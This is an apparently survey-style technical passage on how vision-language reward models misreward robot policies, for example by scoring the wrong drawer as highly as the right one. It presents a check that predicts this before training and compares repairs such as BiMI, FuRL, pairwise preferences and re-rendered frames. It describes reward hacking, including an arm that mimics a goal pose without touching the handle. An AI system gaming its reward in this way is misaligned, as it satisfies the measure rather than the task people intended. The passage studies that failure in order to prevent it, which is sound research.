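4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

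The last step takes some judgement because the set of competing attempts depends on the task. It includes all attempts in the drawer task, but only the successful ones in the stacking task.

Take RoboReward 8B on the drawer task. The initial policy made 512 attempts, with 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, successes and wrong-object failures both averaged 0.95. The mean over all attempts was 0.79, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.72:

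$$\frac{88\times0.95+72\times0.95+352\times0.72}{512}\approx0.79$$

Wrong-object failures scored 0.16 above the mean, and Luo and colleagues predicted that they would become more common. Training raised the share of these failures from 14% to 26%, which was 9.7 points more than with a true completion reward. Scoring successes higher wouldn't have prevented this, because the overall mean would still have been 0.80 if every success had scored a perfect 1.

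The researchers made seven of their nine predictions before training, and all nine were correct. One pass of the check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, so a person can label the videos by hand if there is no simulator. The check also gives a clear result on real video. In the initial policy's 120 trials on the physical robot, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

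The check covers only labelled kinds of failure, and it can't estimate a mean for a failure the initial policy never produces. It also describes weak optimisation, so a reward could pass and still give its highest scores to a few failures that dominate later in training. If the check flags a reward, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. In one drawer study, wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

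### Changing how training uses the score

Much of a frame's similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" comes from the fact that it shows a humanoid robot. Rocamonde and colleagues try to remove this part with a second prompt, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

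$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\|^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to $s$. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary cosine. With $\alpha=1$, only the image's position along the line counts. If the baseline is at 0 and the goal at 1, that position works out as

$$p=\frac12+\frac{s\cdot g-s\cdot b}{2\,(1-g\cdot b)}$$

The fully projected reward therefore depends only on how much better the image fits the goal than the baseline.

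Suppose the baseline is "a chest of drawers", the goal is "a chest of drawers with the middle drawer open", and their cosine is 0.9. With invented image scores, the positions are:

| Picture | Cosine with goal | Cosine with baseline | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drawers closed | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Upper drawer open | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Middle drawer open | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

With the projection, the reward for opening the wrong drawer is three quarters of the way from that for the closed chest to that for opening the right drawer, compared with two thirds under the plain cosine. The projection removes what the two prompts have in common, but an open drawer differs from the baseline whether or not it is the right one.

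In the MountainCar task, the reward rose smoothly towards the summit only when the researchers combined the projection with realistic textures. On labelled frames of the kneeling humanoid, most intermediate values of $\alpha$ brought the reward closer to human judgement, and small encoders gained the most. However, the humanoid's successes all came without the projection, so these experiments don't show that the projection produces better-trained robots. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks with similarity as the only reward, and the agents solved none of them, with or without the projection.

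Huang and colleagues try to stop small false rewards from adding up. Their reward, BiMI (binary mutual information), pays at most once per instruction, and pays less for instructions whose scores often pass the threshold:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf 1[c\ge q]-f,\;0\big)$$

Here $c$ is the similarity score between the agent's behaviour and the current instruction, and $q$ is the threshold. The term $\mathbf 1[c\ge q]$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The discount $f$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which that instruction's score reached the threshold. If the score for "climb down the ladder" did so at 30% of steps, the agent earns 0.7 when it next reaches the threshold. For an instruction whose score did so at 1% of steps, the agent earns 0.99.

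The researchers set the threshold using recordings of correct play, so that at least a chosen share of them passes. This limits how many successes are missed, but not how many failures pass. If the threshold accepts 90% of correct recordings, and an encoder scores the wrong drawer the same as the right one, about 90% of wrong-drawer recordings will pass too.

These are the scores for the version that compares the latest frame with the instruction. The rows without a one-time reward repeat earlier results for comparison:

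| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Plain similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward, no discount | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Plain similarity plus novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, agents trained with a plain similarity reward scored half as much as agents given ordinary training, while agents trained with BiMI scored 50% more than ordinary training. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI mostly stopped rewarding agents for falling off cliffs, and combining it with a novelty reward helped them reach the key more often.

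Huang and colleagues measure these gains against plain similarity. But BiMI plus novelty beat novelty alone by half in Montezuma's Revenge and by only 4% in Minigrid, and did much worse than it in Crafter. The discount itself lowered the Crafter score from 10.7 to 8.0. One possible reason is that the discount does not distinguish an instruction that the agent often fulfils from one that passes by mistake.

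Another option is to keep similarity as a weak guide beside a true success signal. Fu and colleagues add it at a weight of 0.05:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+0.05\,r_t^{\text{similarity}}$$

The task reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Adding raw similarity to it, even at a small weight, lowered average success from 37% to 28%. In one example, a robot arm that was supposed to open a door moved its gripper to where it would be once the door was open, but never touched the handle. The added reward isn't potential-based, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

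FuRL makes two changes. First, a second agent that learns only from the task reward takes turns controlling the robot. This can move the first agent out of positions where it is stuck and lead to a first success. Second, two small networks adjust the encoder's embeddings, using a loss for each pair of frames from a successful and a failed attempt:

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;r(o_{\text{failed}})-r(o_{\text{successful}})+\delta\big)$$

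The loss is zero once the successful frame outscores the failed one by the margin $\delta$. A similar term trains the networks to score later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. The failed frames come from the agents' own attempts, so they can include the positions that received too much reward.

| Reward and method | Average success on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% |
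| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward plus raw similarity | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent | 54% |
| The same, with adjusted embeddings too (FuRL) | 76% |

Before the first success, the full method also ranks failed frames by their closeness to a picture of the goal. Without that picture, it reached 70%. No method ever solved the peg-insertion or pick-and-place tasks. Both require the robot to grasp an object before moving it, so an agent that explores randomly may never find a success to learn from.

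The study doesn't include a run with the second agent but no similarity reward, so the increase from 28% to 54% may come mostly from better exploration. A version of FuRL without the pretrained embeddings also beat the task reward alone, although it did worse than the full method. Similarity therefore seems to help, but it accounts for only part of the gain.

### Changing what the model learns

FuRL learns from failures during training, but a developer can also teach a model about failures beforehand. *Preference VLM* (2025) argues that raw cosine similarity is too coarse for robot manipulation and that encoders need fine-tuning with human feedback. Hard negatives can provide this kind of feedback with less human effort if a program can create them.

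Lee and colleagues did this on a large scale for RoboReward by changing instructions and shortening videos. A vision-language model then rejected examples whose scores didn't match the scoring rules. The smaller model's average error on the benchmark was 1.450 with neither kind of example, 1.075 with changed instructions, and 0.845 with both. In the check, however, the larger RoboReward model still gave the wrong drawer the same average score as the right one.

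Training with changed instructions shows the model one video with several instructions, but a reward has to rank several videos under one instruction. In the encoder tests, training on altered or negated captions mostly improved the choice of caption for a photo, and helped little or not at all with choosing a photo for a caption.

Schroeder and colleagues instead created failures by altering the robot's behaviour. In simulation, they inserted random actions into successful demonstrations and calculated the resulting progress from the distances between robot, object and goal. For real videos, they played short stretches backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work. Both methods produce several levels of success under the same instruction. But random actions rarely make a robot competently complete the wrong task, such as opening the neighbouring drawer.

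The small classifier that Luo and colleagues trained for the drawer task avoided this problem because its 384 labelled attempts included real attempts by policies trained on earlier rewards. It passed the check, giving the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points and hardly changed wrong-object failures, but this was no better than using the classifier alone.

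The result was the same with the similarity reward LIV and the blue decoy cube. When trained on LIV alone, the robot succeeded 6% of the time. Multiplying LIV by a classifier raised this to 88%, but the classifier without LIV also reached 88%, so LIV added nothing measurable once a good classifier was available. However, the classifier had learned from 2,536 labelled attempts, and a new task would need new labels.

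### Changing the question

A vision-language model may find it easier to say which of two pictures is better than to give either one a score. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, build a reward from such comparisons. Their program picks two images from the agent's experience and prompts a model to describe how well each one achieves the goal. A second prompt turns this description into a preference, or into "no difference", in which case the program discards the pair. A small network then learns a reward $r$ that predicts the preferences:

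$$P(\text{image 1 is better})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

As the agent improves, the program collects new comparisons and updates the reward.

The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. Their method beat CLIP similarity on all seven, and CLIP solved only the pole task. Their method also beat a version in which the same vision-language model gave each image a score from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most of these scores were probably 0, which would explain why the reward network learned to predict 0 for everything. Comparisons are still informative when every attempt has failed, because one failure can be closer to success than another.

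That advantage can also reinforce on-topic failures. Suppose the model ranks an open upper drawer above a closed chest 90% of the time, and an open middle drawer above an open upper one 60% of the time. The formula scores the upper drawer $\ln 9\approx2.2$ above the closed chest, but the middle drawer only $\ln 1.5\approx0.4$ above the upper one. If most early attempts leave every drawer closed, opening the upper drawer by mistake scores far above the mean, and the check would flag the reward.

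Wang and colleagues found that preferences became less accurate as the two images got closer in true progress. An untouched chest and one with the wrong drawer open are an extreme case, because neither shows any progress on the task. The experiments didn't test this directly, since each task centred on one object to move. The researchers also made the robot invisible in the three Meta-World tasks to focus the model on the object. Hiding the robot prevents the reward from favouring a gripper that only hovers nearby, but with a real robot it would require editing the images.

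A single image can't show how the agent reached the state in the image. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) therefore compares short recordings, using the first, middle and last frame of each. Three frames can show the order of some events, but they may miss a brief grasp that happens between them.

The developer can also have a model estimate task progress directly. SOLE-R1, the reward model of Schroeder and colleagues, receives the first frame, several recent frames and its own previous estimate, then writes out its reasoning and gives a number from −100 to 100. When the researchers removed the reasoning, robots learned less, mainly because the estimates became flat or noisy, not because the robots exploited them more. The reasoning therefore seems to help the model register small steps, while training on realistic failures does more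 to prevent reward hacking. SOLE-R1 still misses brief events and sometimes gives moderate credit when a gripper is merely close to an object.

The most reliable question is one that a program can answer from the state of the environment. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues tried a reward for each additional millimetre that the middle drawer opened:

$$r_t=\Phi(d_{t+1})-\Phi(d_t),\qquad \Phi(d)=\min\big(d/54\text{ mm},\,1\big)$$

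Opening the middle drawer by 27 mm earns a total reward of 0.5, and opening the upper drawer earns nothing. Over three training runs, success rose by 13.3 points. Wrong-object failures fell by 1.6 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A state check still doesn't measure whatever its author left out. When the researchers rewarded only how far the middle drawer was open at the end, the share of attempts that opened both drawers rose by 3.7 points, because these counted as successes. Hand-written rewards can also include too much. In a task of sweeping a cube into a hole, Wang and colleagues got better results from the vision-language model's preferences than from preferences based on the benchmark's own reward. They suspect this is because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

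### Removing the credit for the wrong object

The simplest idea for correcting Robometer is to score each video under two instructions and subtract. A video of the upper drawer should score highly for "open the top drawer", so the subtraction should lower its reward. Luo and colleagues found the opposite:

| What the robot had opened | Score for "open the middle drawer" | Score for "open the top drawer" | Difference |
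|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.747 | −0.068 |
| Upper drawer | 0.619 | 0.602 | +0.017 |

The difference ranks the wrong drawer above the right one about 81% of the time. Subtraction works only if the model connects each instruction with the right drawer, and the original problem was that it didn't.

The successful repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After an attempt ends, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames to be scored, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named object stay as they were in the original frame. If the robot opened the upper drawer but the instruction didn't name it, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position, so there is much less apparent progress to reward. The method needs no labels and no change to Robometer.

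On the drawer task, this re-rendered reward lowered the average score of the initial policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the most trouble, it lowered their score from 0.67 to 0.01, while successes kept an average of 0.55. Both rewards passed the check, and training gave these results:

| Task and reward | Success before and after | Wrong-object failures before and after |
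|---|---|---|
| Stacking, Robometer with re-rendered frames | 19% → 82% | 20% → 0% |
| Drawer, original Robometer | 17% → 27% | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer with re-rendered frames | 17% → 31% | 14% → 16% |

On the drawer task, training on the re-rendered reward works about as well as training on true completion. The improvement also carried over to the physical robot, even though the policies were trained only in simulation. Policies trained on the re-rendered reward pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer. Their success rates were about the same.

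Two further experiments show that the benefit comes from putting the objects back. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything, the three stacking runs ended with between 47 and 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts. In the second experiment, they gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. This was far too strict for the drawer task, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Successes fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

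The re-rendered reward removes all evidence of what happened to unnamed objects, so a robot that opens another drawer as well as the named one still gets full credit. It also can't correct a mistaken judgement about the named object, such as a high score for a middle drawer that is only half open. It requires both a simulator that can restore past states and a reliable list of the objects each instruction names.

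### The repairs side by side

| Repair | What it needs | What it fixes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt with projection | A second prompt | Credit for an unchanged scene | Wrong actions that also change the scene |
| One-time, discounted reward (BiMI) | Recordings of correct play | False rewards that add up over many steps | Failures that score as high as successes |
| Similarity beside a task reward (FuRL) | A coded test of success | Misleading guidance, once the agent has succeeded | Tasks in which the agent never finds a first success |
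| Hard negatives in general training | Many altered videos or instructions | Failures like those in the training data | Wrong-object failures that the data lack |
| Classifier for one task | Hundreds or thousands of labelled attempts | Wrong-object failures like those it learned from | Other tasks |
| Pairwise preferences | A capable vision-language model and many comparisons | Scores that are the same for nearly every failure | Differences between images with similar progress |
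| Written reasoning about progress | A model trained on realistic failures | Many false reports of success | Brief or hidden events |
| Check on the environment's state | Access to object positions | False rewards for the outcome it measures | Everything it doesn't measure |
| Re-rendered frames | A simulator and a list of named objects | Credit for moving the wrong object | Side effects, and errors about the right object |
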